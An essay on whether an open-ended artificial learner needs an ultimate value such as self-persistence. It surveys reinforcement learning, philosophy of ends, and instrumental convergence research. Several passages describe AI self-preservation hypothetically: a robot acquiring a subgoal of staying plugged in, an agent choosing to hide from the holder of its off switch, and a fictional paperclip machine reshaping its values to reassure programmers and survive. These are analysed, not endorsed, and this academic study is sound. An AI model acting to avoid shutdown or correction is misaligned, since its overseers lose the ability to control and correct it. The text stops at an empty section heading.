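# Whether an artificial learner needs an ultimate value such as self-persistence to keep learning across domains

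## The question and its terms

Open-ended learning is learning that keeps producing new skills or knowledge, with no fixed list of tasks. Some researchers hold that a machine could learn this way across every domain only if it had an ultimate value, something it pursues for its own sake and uses to rank its other aims. A common candidate is self-persistence, the system's own continued existence or working order. Others think that any rich goal, curiosity, or goals that people set would be enough, and some doubt that a learner needs a fixed goal at all.

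Suppose the owners of a household robot that can cook, clean and do laundry put a home freeze-dryer on the counter, a machine the robot's manufacturer did not anticipate. The robot could wipe around it without learning what it does. To learn about it, the robot needs a reason to spend the time, such as an instruction from the owners, a bonus for examining things it cannot yet predict, or a rule that treats every unexplained appliance as a possible danger. Whether the robot has a use for what it learns is a separate question. Suppose it finds out that a drying cycle takes a day and that the shelves get cold enough to damage its grippers. The first fact matters to a robot that has to plan a family's meals and the second to one that has to keep its own hands working, but a robot that seeks only novelty has no further use for either.

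Baldassarre's (2019) review of work in psychology and robotics, *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, describes the same gap between acquiring knowledge and using it. Hunger returns whenever food runs short, but interest in a new object tends to disappear for good once the learner has absorbed the information. The knowledge becomes useful later, when the learner applies it to obtain resources or do what its user wants. On the ultimate-value view, that later use must serve some ultimate value, and the disagreement is over what that value could be. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), which concerns an agent in domestic life, rejects bodily needs as the basis. It argues that signals such as hunger are mainly reactive and cannot settle a conflict between two long-term aspirations, so the agent's motivation starts from ten categories of human value in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's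 theory.

### Reinforcement learning and reward

Much of the debate uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. At each step the learner, or agent, observes its situation and acts; the situation changes, and the learner receives a number, the reward. The reward function is the rule that turns the situation into that number. The learner adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, so as to increase the total reward it expects over the future. Usually later rewards count for less:

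G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

If γ is close to 1, a morning spent on the freeze-dryer can pay for itself through next month's meals.

Diagrams of this picture place the source of reward in the learner's "environment", a term that is often misread. Barto (2012) explains in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that it covers everything outside the learning component, including the rest of the robot's body and memory, so a robot's reward can depend on its battery or its own surprise. Barto also points out that the theory takes the reward function as given. It explains how to pursue a reward but not which reward to install, and the dispute about ultimate values is largely about that choice.

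### Terms that are easy to confuse

A system holds an intrinsic value for its own sake and an instrumental value because it serves another value. LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, gives an example in its entry on terminal values (another name for ultimate values): a student who studies purely for a professional qualification wants good grades as a means to a job. Reinforcement learners acquire something like instrumental values by prediction. A backgammon program can learn to rate an early move highly because it makes a win more likely much later.

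Intrinsic *motivation* is a different thing, despite the shared adjective. It is reward for learning, novelty or competence itself. The psychologist Harry Harlow used the term in 1950 for rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no food in prospect. The phrase describes what a reward is for, whereas "intrinsic value" describes where something stands among a system's aims. A formula in Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, helps to keep them apart:

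R_total = R_ext + βR_int

Here R_ext is reward from the environment or a human designer, R_int is an internal reward such as curiosity, and β is the weight on the internal reward. If a robot maximises this sum, its ultimate value is the whole sum, and curiosity is one part of it. β determines how much dusting the robot will give up to look inside the freeze-dryer. With β at zero, the robot might still investigate the machine because it needed to do so to cook dinner. That exploration would have instrumental value but no intrinsic motivation.

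Usage is even less consistent for homeostasis, the keeping of internal quantities such as energy or temperature near the levels that the system needs. In this literature, a drive is a measure of how far those quantities are from those levels. Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, call avoiding death the most fundamental goal of life, equate it with homeostasis, and hypothesise that curiosity and other intrinsic motivations could emerge from it. Yet they label homeostasis an *extrinsic* motivation. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, also puts "extrinsic" and "homeostatic" under one heading. This grouping fits Baldassarre's scheme for organisms, in which extrinsic motivations are those that secure material resources, as hunger does. For robots, however, Baldassarre reserves "extrinsic" for the user's goals,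 so it is unclear how to classify a robot's motivation to keep its own battery charged. Subasioglu and Subasioglu instead treat self-preservation as intrinsic. They place it among a system's "core directives" and count any reward that stems from those directives under R_int.

One author's "extrinsic motivation" may thus be another's ultimate value, so what matters is which aim each author ranks highest, not what they call it. Barto doubts that there is a sharp line between extrinsic and intrinsic reward and proposes a continuum. Eating affects evolutionary success directly, while play affects it through a long and uncertain chain of causes, and people tend to call rewards like those of play intrinsic.

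The designer's goal is also separate from the learner's own. A manufacturer that wants its robots to last ten years can fit thick bumpers, and the robots will persist without valuing persistence. For this reason, the LessWrong entry excludes the makers' purpose from a system's terminal values, and it treats evolution the same way. Natural selection favoured whatever spread human genes, yet humans do not have spreading their genes as a goal. They care about friendship, health and curiosity, which once helped spread those genes.

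In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) built a small artificial version of this situation. Simple controllers take turns steering a simulated body in a virtual Petri dish. Each controller has a clock that runs down twenty times more slowly near food, and when the clock runs out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the body. Controllers that keep the body near food therefore leave more descendants, although no controller receives a reward or any reading of its remaining time. Shkolnikov grants that persistence acts as a fitness criterion on the population, but the controllers themselves have no objective, so none of them holds self-persistence as a value.

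### Two definitions of open-ended learning

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, start from a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be designs, behaviours or successive versions of a policy, and an observer who tries to predict them. The observer has seen the artifacts up to time t and predicts the one at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction and E for an average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if and only if its artifacts are both novel and learnable:

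- *Novelty.* For every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen so far, something harder to predict is still to come.
- *Learnability.* For every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. A longer history makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

A television that shows random noise fails on novelty, because the observer eventually learns the distribution of the noise and has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary, unrelated kinds of noise, it fails on learnability, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Under the definition, a system can also be open-ended for a limited time and then stop. Hughes and colleagues put the limit at about a month of training for AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants.

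*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) starts with a process that generates "tokens" over time, which can be anything from observations to goals. An observer considers the process open-ended if, after any time t, it generates a token that is new from that observer's perspective. A goal-conditioned agent maps its history and current goal to a probability distribution over actions. It is an *open-ended* goal-conditioned agent when it uses goals generated by an open-ended process. These goals may come from outside or wholly from the agent. In the second case the agent is autotelic, which means that it invents its own goals and practises reaching them. Sigaud and colleagues call an autotelic agent teachable if other agents can influence its goal generation.

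AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, meets the definition of Hughes and colleagues, who use it as an example. Its successive policies kept surprising expert players, and the experts could improve by studying them. But AlphaGo only ever had one goal, to win at Go, and so it is not an open-ended goal-conditioned agent. (It could still pass the looser test for an open-ended process, with policies as the tokens.)

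Sigaud and colleagues give a case that fails in the opposite direction, in which an agent has the goal of counting to N and N keeps increasing forever. The goals are open-ended to an observer who accepts each larger number as new. But an observer who has worked out the rule predicts every later goal without error, so the goals lack novelty in the sense of Hughes and colleagues, which requires prediction error to rise.

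Neither definition covers everything the household robot needs. AlphaGo's discoveries are limited to Go. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not imply that the agent improves at anything, and they treat retaining old skills as a further property, lifelong learning. A robot that learns across domains has to encounter new things, improve, and remember what it learned. An experiment can therefore satisfy one of these definitions and still provide little evidence about ultimate values.

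### Three claims of rising strength

The thesis that a learner needs self-persistence combines three claims that are better judged separately. The *ultimate-value claim* is that a learner needs some ultimate value to keep learning across domains. The *built-in claim* adds that a designer or evolution must fix this value before learning starts. The *self-persistence claim* adds that the value must be the learner's own persistence.

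Few authors make all of these claims. Ali Minai, in a contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), writes that agents with general intelligence must have self-motivation, drives and internally generated objectives, but does not single out one drive as ultimate. Subasioglu and Subasioglu accept that basic values must be built in, since their framework requires that the basic directives "are not themselves acquired". However, they allow a machine's directive to be a programmed purpose instead of survival, and they report no implemented system. Horibe and Yoshida come closest to claiming that the ultimate value must be self-persistence, but they propose persistence as a source of open-ended behaviour and do not argue that every other source must fail.

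Each claim can also be that a value is necessary, sufficient or merely helpful, and different evidence counts against each version. A value is necessary if no learner can keep learning without it, sufficient if having it guarantees that learning continues, and helpful if a given learner does better with it than without it.

| Claim | Evidence against "necessary" | Evidence against "sufficient" | Evidence against "helpful" |
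|---|---|---|---|
| Some ultimate value | A learner with no top-ranked aim keeps learning across domains | A learner with a clear ultimate value stops learning | Matched learners with and without one learn equally well |
| A built-in one | A learner whose top value formed or changed during learning keeps learning across domains | A learner with a built-in ultimate value stops learning | Matched learners that acquire their top value learn equally well |
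| Self-persistence | A learner with a different ultimate value keeps learning across domains | A learner that values and secures its own persistence stops learning | Another ultimate value in the same learner works equally well |

The claim that an ultimate value is sufficient for learning is the easiest to reject. The LessWrong entry mentions a simple chess program whose implicit terminal value is to win, and such a program need not learn anything. Curiosity does not guarantee continued learning either. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews cases in which curiosity rewards did not sustain exploration. In the first of Shkolnikov's simulated worlds, selection for persistence settled on a constant backward push that used no sensor and held the body just inside the feeding zone. Shkolnikov built a steering controller by hand that used the sensors and performed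 better, but selection did not find it. The result bears on the claim only indirectly, because persistence was just the selection criterion and the controllers were tiny, but it does show that pressure to persist can reward behavior that requires no knowledge of the surroundings.

Necessity is harder to test, partly because defenders of an ultimate value can reinterpret counterexamples to fit their claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes biological values as plural, triggered by context and often inconsistent, and argues that this pluralism keeps intelligence adaptive. If that is right, animals are counterexamples to the claim that a learner needs an ultimate value. A defender can reply that all those values serve survival in the end, but an observer can redescribe almost any behaviour after the fact as the pursuit of something. The claim has content only if its defenders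 name the value beforehand and predict what the learner will sacrifice for it.

The LessWrong entry treats maximising the reward function as a reinforcement learning system's terminal value. On that reading, every ordinary reinforcement learner has an ultimate value by construction, so its success cannot show that learners in general need one. A learner that took its highest goals from the people around it would look like a counterexample to the claim that learners need a built-in ultimate value. Defenders of the claim would probably reply that the rule by which the learner adopts goals is its built-in value. They would then need evidence that the system pursues the rule for its own sake and does not merely use it to learn.

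Instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different ultimate goals make the same means useful, complicates the self-persistence claim. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) traces the standard account to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who both count self-preservation among those means. A robot that recharges itself may value a full battery only because it cannot cook without one. An experimenter could test this by making the two aims conflict, for instance with a meal that the robot can finish only by ruining its battery. Even if the robot reliably saved itself, its behavior would show only that it has self-persistence as a high value, not that it needed that value to learn. No number of self-maintaining robots could establish that need, but one broad learner with a different ultimate value would refute the claim.

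A controlled comparison could test whether self-persistence helps. Baldassarre describes a suitable design, which an existing robotics competition uses. In the first phase, a simulated arm with a camera and gripper plays freely with objects and receives no goals or rewards. In the second, the organisers test it on tasks it has not seen. This roughly measures what *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) proposes as the main function of intrinsic motivation, which is to build an internal model of the world that lets an agent take on new tasks with little or no practice. Learners that differ only in their ultimate value could go through the same two phases. Sigaud and colleagues caution that such a test does not strictly evaluate open-endedness, and suggest tracking how fast an agent discovers or masters new goals to see whether the curve flattens. The choice of test tasks also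 matters, because a robot that has practised keeping itself charged has an advantage on tasks that drain the battery.

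## Must a learner have one ultimate end, and must it be its own persistence?

### The shared-context argument

A learner that has picked up several unrelated skills may have trouble using them together. Defenders of an ultimate value think a single top-ranked end solves this by giving the skills a shared context. In their view, the learner can use that end to rank aims that compete for the same time or energy, decide which facts in an unfamiliar domain deserve attention, and find new value in a skill learned for another purpose when circumstances change.

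Suppose a household robot has learned to find chargers, open doors and read people's timetables. The manufacturer trained each skill separately, giving the robot a point for docking at a charger, opening a door or correctly predicting who will be in which room. At 8:40 one morning, the battery has less than an hour left. The only charger is in the study, behind a closed door, and someone is scheduled to be on a video call there from nine until ten. The charging skill sends the robot to the study whether or not a call is on. Opening the study door earns the same point as opening any other door, and the robot earns its prediction point as soon as it works out that the study will be busy. None of the three rewards determines whether it should hurry, wait or interrupt the call.

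If staying in working order is the robot's one end above the three skills, then charging before nine becomes urgent, because the battery will be flat by the time the call ends. The robot has reason to open the study door but not the larder door. The timetable matters because it shows how many minutes are left.

The next week brings thunderstorms. For the separately trained skills the weather is irrelevant, since docking earns a point even during a power cut. A robot that has to keep running has a reason to learn which skies come before power cuts. When the power does fail, its old skills change in worth without further practice: opening doors now gets it to the generator in the garage, and the timetable tells it when someone will be home to start the generator. If V(s) is how well the robot can expect to achieve its end from situation s, then

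worth of skill k in s = V(s, with k) − V(s, without k).

This quantity varies with the situation, whereas the training reward for an open door is one point in any weather.

The manufacturer could also have programmed the robot to maximise the sum of its three rewards over the years. That sum would be an ultimate value in the thin sense, and it would even supply a shared context, because the robot can't open doors with a flat battery. But the robot might then open and shut the larder all morning, recharge to carry on, and study storms only because they interrupt it. The argument therefore needs an ultimate value that makes a wide range of things worth learning, not just any ultimate value.

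Each step of the argument also proves a little less than it seems to. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), from the company of the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, illustrates the ranking step with a chess machine that must also play checkers and has to weigh one game against the other. Omohundro's answer is a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Such a function is weaker than an ultimate end, because a machine can prefer this game of chess to that game of checkers without playing both for the sake of some further thing. Several independent ends, each with a weight, would rank the options just as well.

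Revaluing a skill depends mostly on shared knowledge. A robot with three rewards and a single map of the house could open the study door to earn its charging point, if it knew what was behind the door. The skill would have to serve a current aim, but that aim could be minor. A single end contributes most at the relevance step, where its content makes a large difference. A robot whose end is to stay in working order has a reason to learn about storms but probably none to learn about the piano in the sitting room. If its end were for the family's evenings to go well, both would matter, since a storm also stops the oven. A top-ranked end directs attention by letting the learner ignore what doesn't serve it, which is a problem if that end is supposed to sustain learning in *every* domain.

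Subasioglu and Subasioglu offer a current version of the view, calling a system's core directives the ultimate "why" behind all its behaviour. In their account, curiosity arises from these directives, and the system seeks new experiences because a better model of the world helps it serve them. But they require a small set of directives rather than a single end, and they borrow a rule from MicroPsi, an earlier design for an artificial mind, in which needs act at the same time, each with its own weight. The robot's competing aims would then be ranked by weight, with no higher aim.

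They also claim, going beyond the shared-context argument, that directives shape how a system organises its knowledge, so that two systems with identical experience and different directives would group the same facts differently. One copy of the household robot might connect the study with sockets, storms and the garage, while a copy that serves the family's evenings might connect it with the person who is always late for dinner. They think their framework is easiest to refute on this point, and they propose comparing two such copies. A positive result would show that ends influence learning itself as well as the later use of what was learned, but not that a system without directives learns less or stops sooner. Their own survey of four systems is awkward for that further claim. They judge that a frontier language model has no core directives and that LIDA, an older cognitive architecture,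 has them in part, yet they grant that the language model is far more capable. They conclude that capability is the wrong thing to measure, but someone who thinks that broad competence has to grow out of directives can't give that answer.

### Aristotle, Dewey and Schmidtz on last ends

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* opens with a similar ordering of aims. Bridle-making serves riding, riding serves strategy, and strategy aims at victory. Aristotle argues that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on forever and desire would be pointless. He concludes that people must want something for its own sake, and that this is the highest good.

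The argument may rule out endless chains, but it leaves a gap. Write T(c, e) for "chain c ends in e". Then

∀c ∃e T(c, e) does not entail ∃e ∀c T(c, e).

Every chain of aims can end somewhere without all of them ending in the same place, just as every road in a country can lead to a town without all of them leading to the same town. Elizabeth Anscombe made this criticism of Aristotle in *Intention* (1957), and some scholars reply that he meant his opening only as a conditional and argued for a single end later. The household robot might charge to stay in working order and read timetables to avoid disturbing people, with no further aim that both serve. A chain might also form a loop, which would give the robot a reason for every step without a final aim. For example, it might charge so that it can cook, and cook well so that its owners keep paying for its electricity.

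Aristotle can also be read as allowing an ultimate end that is broader than a single goal. He calls this end *eudaimonia*, usually translated as happiness or flourishing, and says that people choose honour, pleasure and virtue both for themselves and for its sake. Scholars disagree about whether flourishing is one dominant activity or a life that includes many such goods. On the inclusive reading, a person's ultimate end is largely a name for these goods and the way they fit together. This makes the claim that a learner needs one ultimate end much easier to accept, but the claim then comes close to saying that a learner needs a workable mixture of aims.

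John Dewey questioned whether ends must be settled before means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he retells Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, people find that they like the taste, and from then on they burn down houses whenever they want pork. The story is funny because nobody can sensibly value a dinner without considering what it takes to get it. For Dewey, people form an "end-in-view" to guide their actions and revise it as they learn what pursuing it involves. Aristotle had compared knowledge of the good to an archer's target. Dewey reversed the comparison in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), arguing that people set up targets because targets improve the shooting.

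A robot that aims to keep the kitchen floor spotless might discover that its mopping keeps the children out every afternoon, and settle for a floor that is clean by bedtime. A defender of ultimate values will object that the robot must have had a further end, such as the family's comfort, or it would have had no reason to count this as an improvement. Dewey would answer that a particular difficulty prompted the change, and that removing the difficulty is enough to make it an improvement. They disagree about whether the standard for revising an aim has to exist before the difficulty arises. In people it is hard to tell whether it does. In an ordinary reinforcement learner, the reward function is a standard set in advance, and the learner has no means of questioning it, so a designer who agrees with Dewey has to build a part of the system that can question it.

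David Schmidtz, in "Choosing Ends" (1994), describes ends that a person achieves by acquiring other ends. He calls them maieutic, from the Greek word for midwifery. For example, someone who wants to settle on a career can do so by taking up medicine, which gives them new goals. They may first adopt these goals in order to settle on a career, but in time they care about patients for their own sake. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a philosophical paper on the motives of advanced machines, describes a comparable case in which a person decides to have a child, predicting that they will come to love it for itself, though they do not yet particularly value the future child.

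Schmidtz's idea supports the ultimate-value view only in part. A machine could start with the end of finding things worth doing, much as the autotelic agents of Sigaud and colleagues start with a way of generating goals, and this end would be a kind of built-in value. But it would not be enough for the shared-context argument. Once the robot has taken up cooking and gardening, the end of finding things worth doing does not determine which comes first when both need attention at six o'clock. The robot also does not need to relate what it learns about soil to that original end, because gardening already gives it a reason to learn about soil.

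### Goals that form with the agent

Dewey and Schmidtz both begin with someone who already has aims. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, start before there is an agent with goals. They criticize a well-known definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, on which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition takes the agent, its boundary with the environment and its goals as given. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that defining a goal already defines a problem, and that general intelligence begins earlier, when problems first become apparent. They borrow from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze the idea that neither the subject of experience nor its objects exist ready-made, and they call the process that forms both individuation. Their everyday example is babies learning to talk, who develop clear speech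 even though nothing they say is clear at first.

They also consider whether one goal could be general enough for every domain, and call such a goal an absurdity. A "universal goal" would have to include every particular goal, so whatever the agent did for some of them would damage others. For example, cleaning the kitchen table would frustrate the goal of having a messy one. An agent acquires a point of view by favouring some outcomes over others, and a universal goal leaves out that choice.

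This objection is effective against a goal that tries to contain all the others, but self-persistence is one definite goal, and its defenders expect interest in other domains to follow from the needs of survival. The more general argument, that goals can form gradually as something becomes an agent, describes a real possibility, but it is conceptual and gives an engineer little to build. A machine that started with no goals would still have some rule that determined which of its changes lasted. It is unclear whether that rule would count as a value, as it is with a learner's rule for adopting other people's goals.

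Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who leads the SingularityNET project, builds on Weinbaum's work but moves back towards persistence. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, he describes an intelligent system as one that keeps itself in existence as an individual (individuation) and transforms itself into something beyond what it currently is (self-transcendence), in unpredictable conditions and with limited resources. He holds that other goals tend to be subgoals of one of these two. Since the core of individuation is survival, that part of his view is very close to the self-persistence claim.

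The other half is in tension with it. Goertzel describes a chain of systems in which each transforms itself into the next with only a crude idea of what its successor will be like. A system that valued its current self above everything would refuse the first transformation. He writes that an observer can often identify in hindsight which goals such a system was pursuing, but generally can't say beforehand which goals it will appear to pursue after a transformation. This makes the theory much less useful as evidence, since nobody could name the value in advance. Goertzel also allows that a system need not have any top-level motivational structure, although he suspects there is more to be said. And he builds the link between intelligence and individuality into his definition of intelligence. A superhuman machine that covered the universe with paperclips would destroy its own individuality,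 so on his theory it would be more like an atom bomb than a general intelligence.

### Survival as a means

Even if a learner needs an ultimate end, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives reason to doubt that the end must be survival. According to the thesis, a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it could ultimately want, so a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

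"Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. The thesis is about which combinations of skill and goal are possible, not how a system acquires the skill. A brilliant machine might have the goal of counting sand even if learning to count sand would not have made it brilliant. Orthogonality therefore counts against the idea that an intelligent system must value its survival for its own sake, but it leaves open which goals could have led a beginner to become intelligent.

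The theory of instrumental convergence bears more directly on learning. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted". (Work on homeostasis uses "drive" in a different sense.) Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) applies the idea to a robot whose utility function covers only chess. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so a future in which that happens has very low utility. It therefore acquires the subgoal of staying plugged in, although nobody gave it any concern for its own existence.

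Bostrom argues more cautiously that an agent whose goal extends into the future can, in many situations, do more for that goal by still being around. He therefore thinks that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, even agents that don't value survival for its own sake would care about it to some degree. If he is right, a robot with a demanding long-term goal would work out the value of self-persistence for itself, without a designer adding it. For example, a robot that must serve dinner every evening for ten years needs a charged battery and undamaged grippers throughout that time.

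A rich goal leads to self-persistence more dependably than self-persistence leads to rich goals. A robot that values cooking has a reason to keep itself running, but one that values only its own persistence has a reason to cook only if its owners maintain robots that cook. If the electricity is free and nobody checks, the second robot could plug itself in and stay there.

Bostrom's list of convergent means also includes better reasoning and many kinds of information, so the same theory offers a reason to learn that needs neither curiosity nor a survival instinct. Decision theory gives the value of a piece of information as

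E[the best expected utility after learning it] − the best expected utility without it.

Suppose the robot can either roast a chicken, which scores 10 points if the power stays on and 0 if it fails, or make a cold supper, which scores 6. Power cuts happen on half of the evenings in the storm season. Without a forecast, roasting would score 5 on average, so the robot makes cold suppers and scores 6. If it could predict power cuts perfectly from the weather, it would roast only on the evenings without one and average ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. Learning about the weather is therefore worth 2 points an evening to a robot whose only goal is to serve good dinners.

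In formal models this value is never negative, and it is zero for information that will never change a decision. Bostrom concludes that an agent has no general reason to seek knowledge it can't use, and that one with reliable expert advice might prefer to know less if learning takes time and effort. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its own brain, after which the animal persists perfectly well with less learning. The weather calculation also requires the robot to know in advance which answers are possible and how likely they are. It has no such list when an unfamiliar machine arrives, and this is the strongest case for a bonus that rewards exploration directly.

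A similar argument can be made for a built-in concern with survival. A robot that serves dinner has to know that stairs can break it before it can work out that avoiding them helps it do its job, and the fall that teaches it this may destroy it. Bostrom himself expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise instrumental reasons. A beginner could therefore gain a good deal from a built-in aversion to damage even if an expert would gain nothing. This supports persistence as a useful starting value, but it doesn't show that every learner needs it.

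Defenders of persistence have a stronger reply, that a system must exist to pursue anything. Subasioglu and Subasioglu acknowledge that self-preservation and resource acquisition would arise as subgoals even if no designer intended them. They still keep computational integrity and sufficient energy among the directives because, they argue, a system can't have lasting goals without them. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Freestone reverses Bostrom's order. He argues that self-perpetuation is the nearest thing to a final goal in nature, because living things that fail to perpetuate themselves disappear, and whatever else an organism or machine does either contributes to self-perpetuation or tends to vanish.

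Freestone admits that the central point is a tautology. It concerns what lasts, so it can't establish what a system aims at. Chess players have to breathe to finish a game, but it doesn't follow that they play chess in order to breathe. A robot can also go on learning without representing its own survival at all if its owners charge and repair it. Freestone even describes a machine with no drive for its own existence that gains immense power, destroys humanity and then shuts down because nobody is left to run the power stations. If such a machine is conceivable, then a system could conceivably be very competent without that drive.

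### How far convergence holds

The redundancy argument is only as strong as the theory of convergence behind it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has tested that theory using decision theory, first in a draft and then in a published paper. *Instrumental Convergence?* distinguishes the claim that having something might be useful to an agent from the claim that pursuing it might be rational, which people often conflate. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he does not try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Likewise, survival might be useful to a machine that has better uses for its time and effort than protecting itself.

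Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires nobody knows. A "world" is one complete way things might turn out, and D(w) is how well world w would satisfy Sia. To avoid favouring any kind of desire, he samples D at random: every world has the same average value, values above the average are as likely as values equally far below it, and the value of one world carries no information about another. If P_A(w) is the probability of world w given that Sia does A, then A is better for her than B exactly when

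Σ [P_A(w) − P_B(w)] · D(w) > 0, summing over all worlds.

The terms in brackets add up to zero, so the common average cancels, and the remainder is as likely to be positive as negative. Random desires are therefore just as likely to favour option A as option B, whatever the two options are, even if A is hiding from the person who holds the off switch and B is letting them press it.

Sia does show some biases when she has three or more options or a series of choices. If the values follow a bell curve, she leans slightly towards acts whose results are more certain. In Gallow's illustration, three acts that leave different amounts to chance have probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being her best choice. She also tends to preserve her desires and prefers choices that lead to further choices. For example, if she is offered ten prizes, one a day, each equally likely to be her favourite,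 and taking one ends the game, she has a reason to wait on the first day in nine cases out of ten.

Gallow gives an example in which a preference for further choices favours risking death. An agent, Sia, can take a safe option, which ends the game and leaves her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if she picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, she is, other things being equal, much more likely to play. The abstract of the published version, *Instrumental Divergence*, again reports the biases towards certainty and towards keeping one's desires.

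A commenter on the draft objected that Gallow's models leave out actions that put Sia in a better position for later. In a long series of choices where better technology gives her more control over what follows, the commenter expected most random desires to favour improving the technology early. Gallow replied that two biases compete in such a case. More plans run through the improvement, but they are also less predictable, and he could not say which effect would be larger. The commenter answered that comparing two complete plans misses the point. Random desires may well be equally likely to favour a particular plan that starts with the improvement or one that doesn't, but nearly all the *best* plans can still start with it, because it makes every later action more powerful. To remove both biases, the commenter suggested a case with no uncertainty and a constant number of actions, in which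 the improvement lets each later action change the world by 0.1 instead of 0.01. The exchange suggests that convergence depends on the environment and can't be inferred from rationality alone.

Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, for instance whether anything that raises the probability of success counts. Bostrom considers goal preservation in a way more basic than survival, because software that can copy itself or change bodies may have little reason to protect any one body. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute that a rational agent will protect its goals from change. They argue that giving up a goal is not a failure to pursue the means to it, because the agent no longer has that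 goal. If they are right, instrumental reasoning does not require a learner to keep its ultimate end fixed, which removes one reason to think it needs a permanent top-ranked value.

Gallow's result weakens the redundancy argument less than it weakens predictions about unknown superintelligences. He sets aside the likelihood that training a system for a task would make it want to do that task, but a robot's designer does train it for a task. The designer needs survival to be useful for the robot's particular goal, not for almost every goal, and it is useful for a goal like providing ten years of dinners. By contrast, one of Gallow's examples is an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to improve its mind or gather resources, since that would only delay the milk. Short, simple goals give an agent little reason to survive or learn, so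 a designer who wants both to come from instrumental reasoning has to choose a goal that is long and varied enough to require them.

### What selection adds

Another argument for persistence is based on competition. The philosopher Nick Land rejects the idea that intelligence serves a fixed goal as it grows. He argues that every final value in nature began as an instrumental one that grew out of proportion. Animals that enjoyed food for its own sake did better than animals that would have had to work out its uses. By the same logic, machines that value survival, resources and capability for their own sake should outlast machines that value them only as means to something else.

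Supporters of this view add that a narrow goal creates ongoing work. A machine whose goal is making paperclips has to work out again what counts as a paperclip each time its understanding of physics improves, while a rival that values its own capability has less to redefine. They also point to human history, in which an urge to explore the next valley eventually led to astronomy. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis answer that a paperclip machine can do science and gather resources for as long as they are useful, without valuing either for its own sake. Nobody knows whether the extra work of redefining a goal would ever decide a contest between machines. Land's argument also doesn't quite support self-persistence as the ultimate value, because he expects the winning value to be intelligence itself, with survival as one of its conditions.

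Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue more carefully for a related conclusion in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. They say a rational machine would ordinarily keep its utility function, because that function is best by the machine's current standards. The exception is when other agents can at least partly observe the function and treat the machine differently because of it. For example, a gunman with a brain scanner might threaten to destroy everything the machine values unless it starts to value something else. Changing its values would then be the best choice by its old values.

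How much a machine would change its utility function depends on how powerful the other agents around it are. If it is by far the most powerful, they give it no reason to change. If a few others are strong enough to matter, it will probably make some modifications so that they trust it or hesitate to threaten it. Miller and colleagues expect it to give up almost its entire original utility function for one optimised for survival only in a hyper-competitive environment, where doing slightly worse than its peers would probably mean destruction, and then only under certain further conditions. Their argument challenges only the strong orthogonality thesis, on which almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is possible in *any* environment, and not the weak thesis, on which almost any pairing is possible in *some* environment.

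These claims are about which systems survive competition, not what an individual learner needs. Competition can fill a population with machines that value their own survival by removing the rest, including some that were learning faster. It can also favour persistence without favouring much learning, as it did in the first of Shkolnikov's virtual worlds. A household robot is not competing with thousands of rivals at the edge of survival. If its manufacturer scraps the models that customers dislike, the remaining robots will be the ones people find useful, and they may or may not care whether they last.

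Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story about a machine of less than human intelligence that wants only paperclips. It makes itself more intelligent because that will mean more paperclips. It begins to alter its values only after it reaches roughly human level, and it does so to reassure its programmers. Its values come to centre on survival much later, after it has spread through nearby galaxies and met thousands of competitors. The story is fiction and can't show that a real machine would learn so much from such a narrow goal. But it doesn't fit well with the claim that a learner needs self-persistence as an ultimate value. Even in this account, where selection can replace nearly everything a machine cares about, most of the learning happens before survival becomes an ultimate value.

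## What living organisms show

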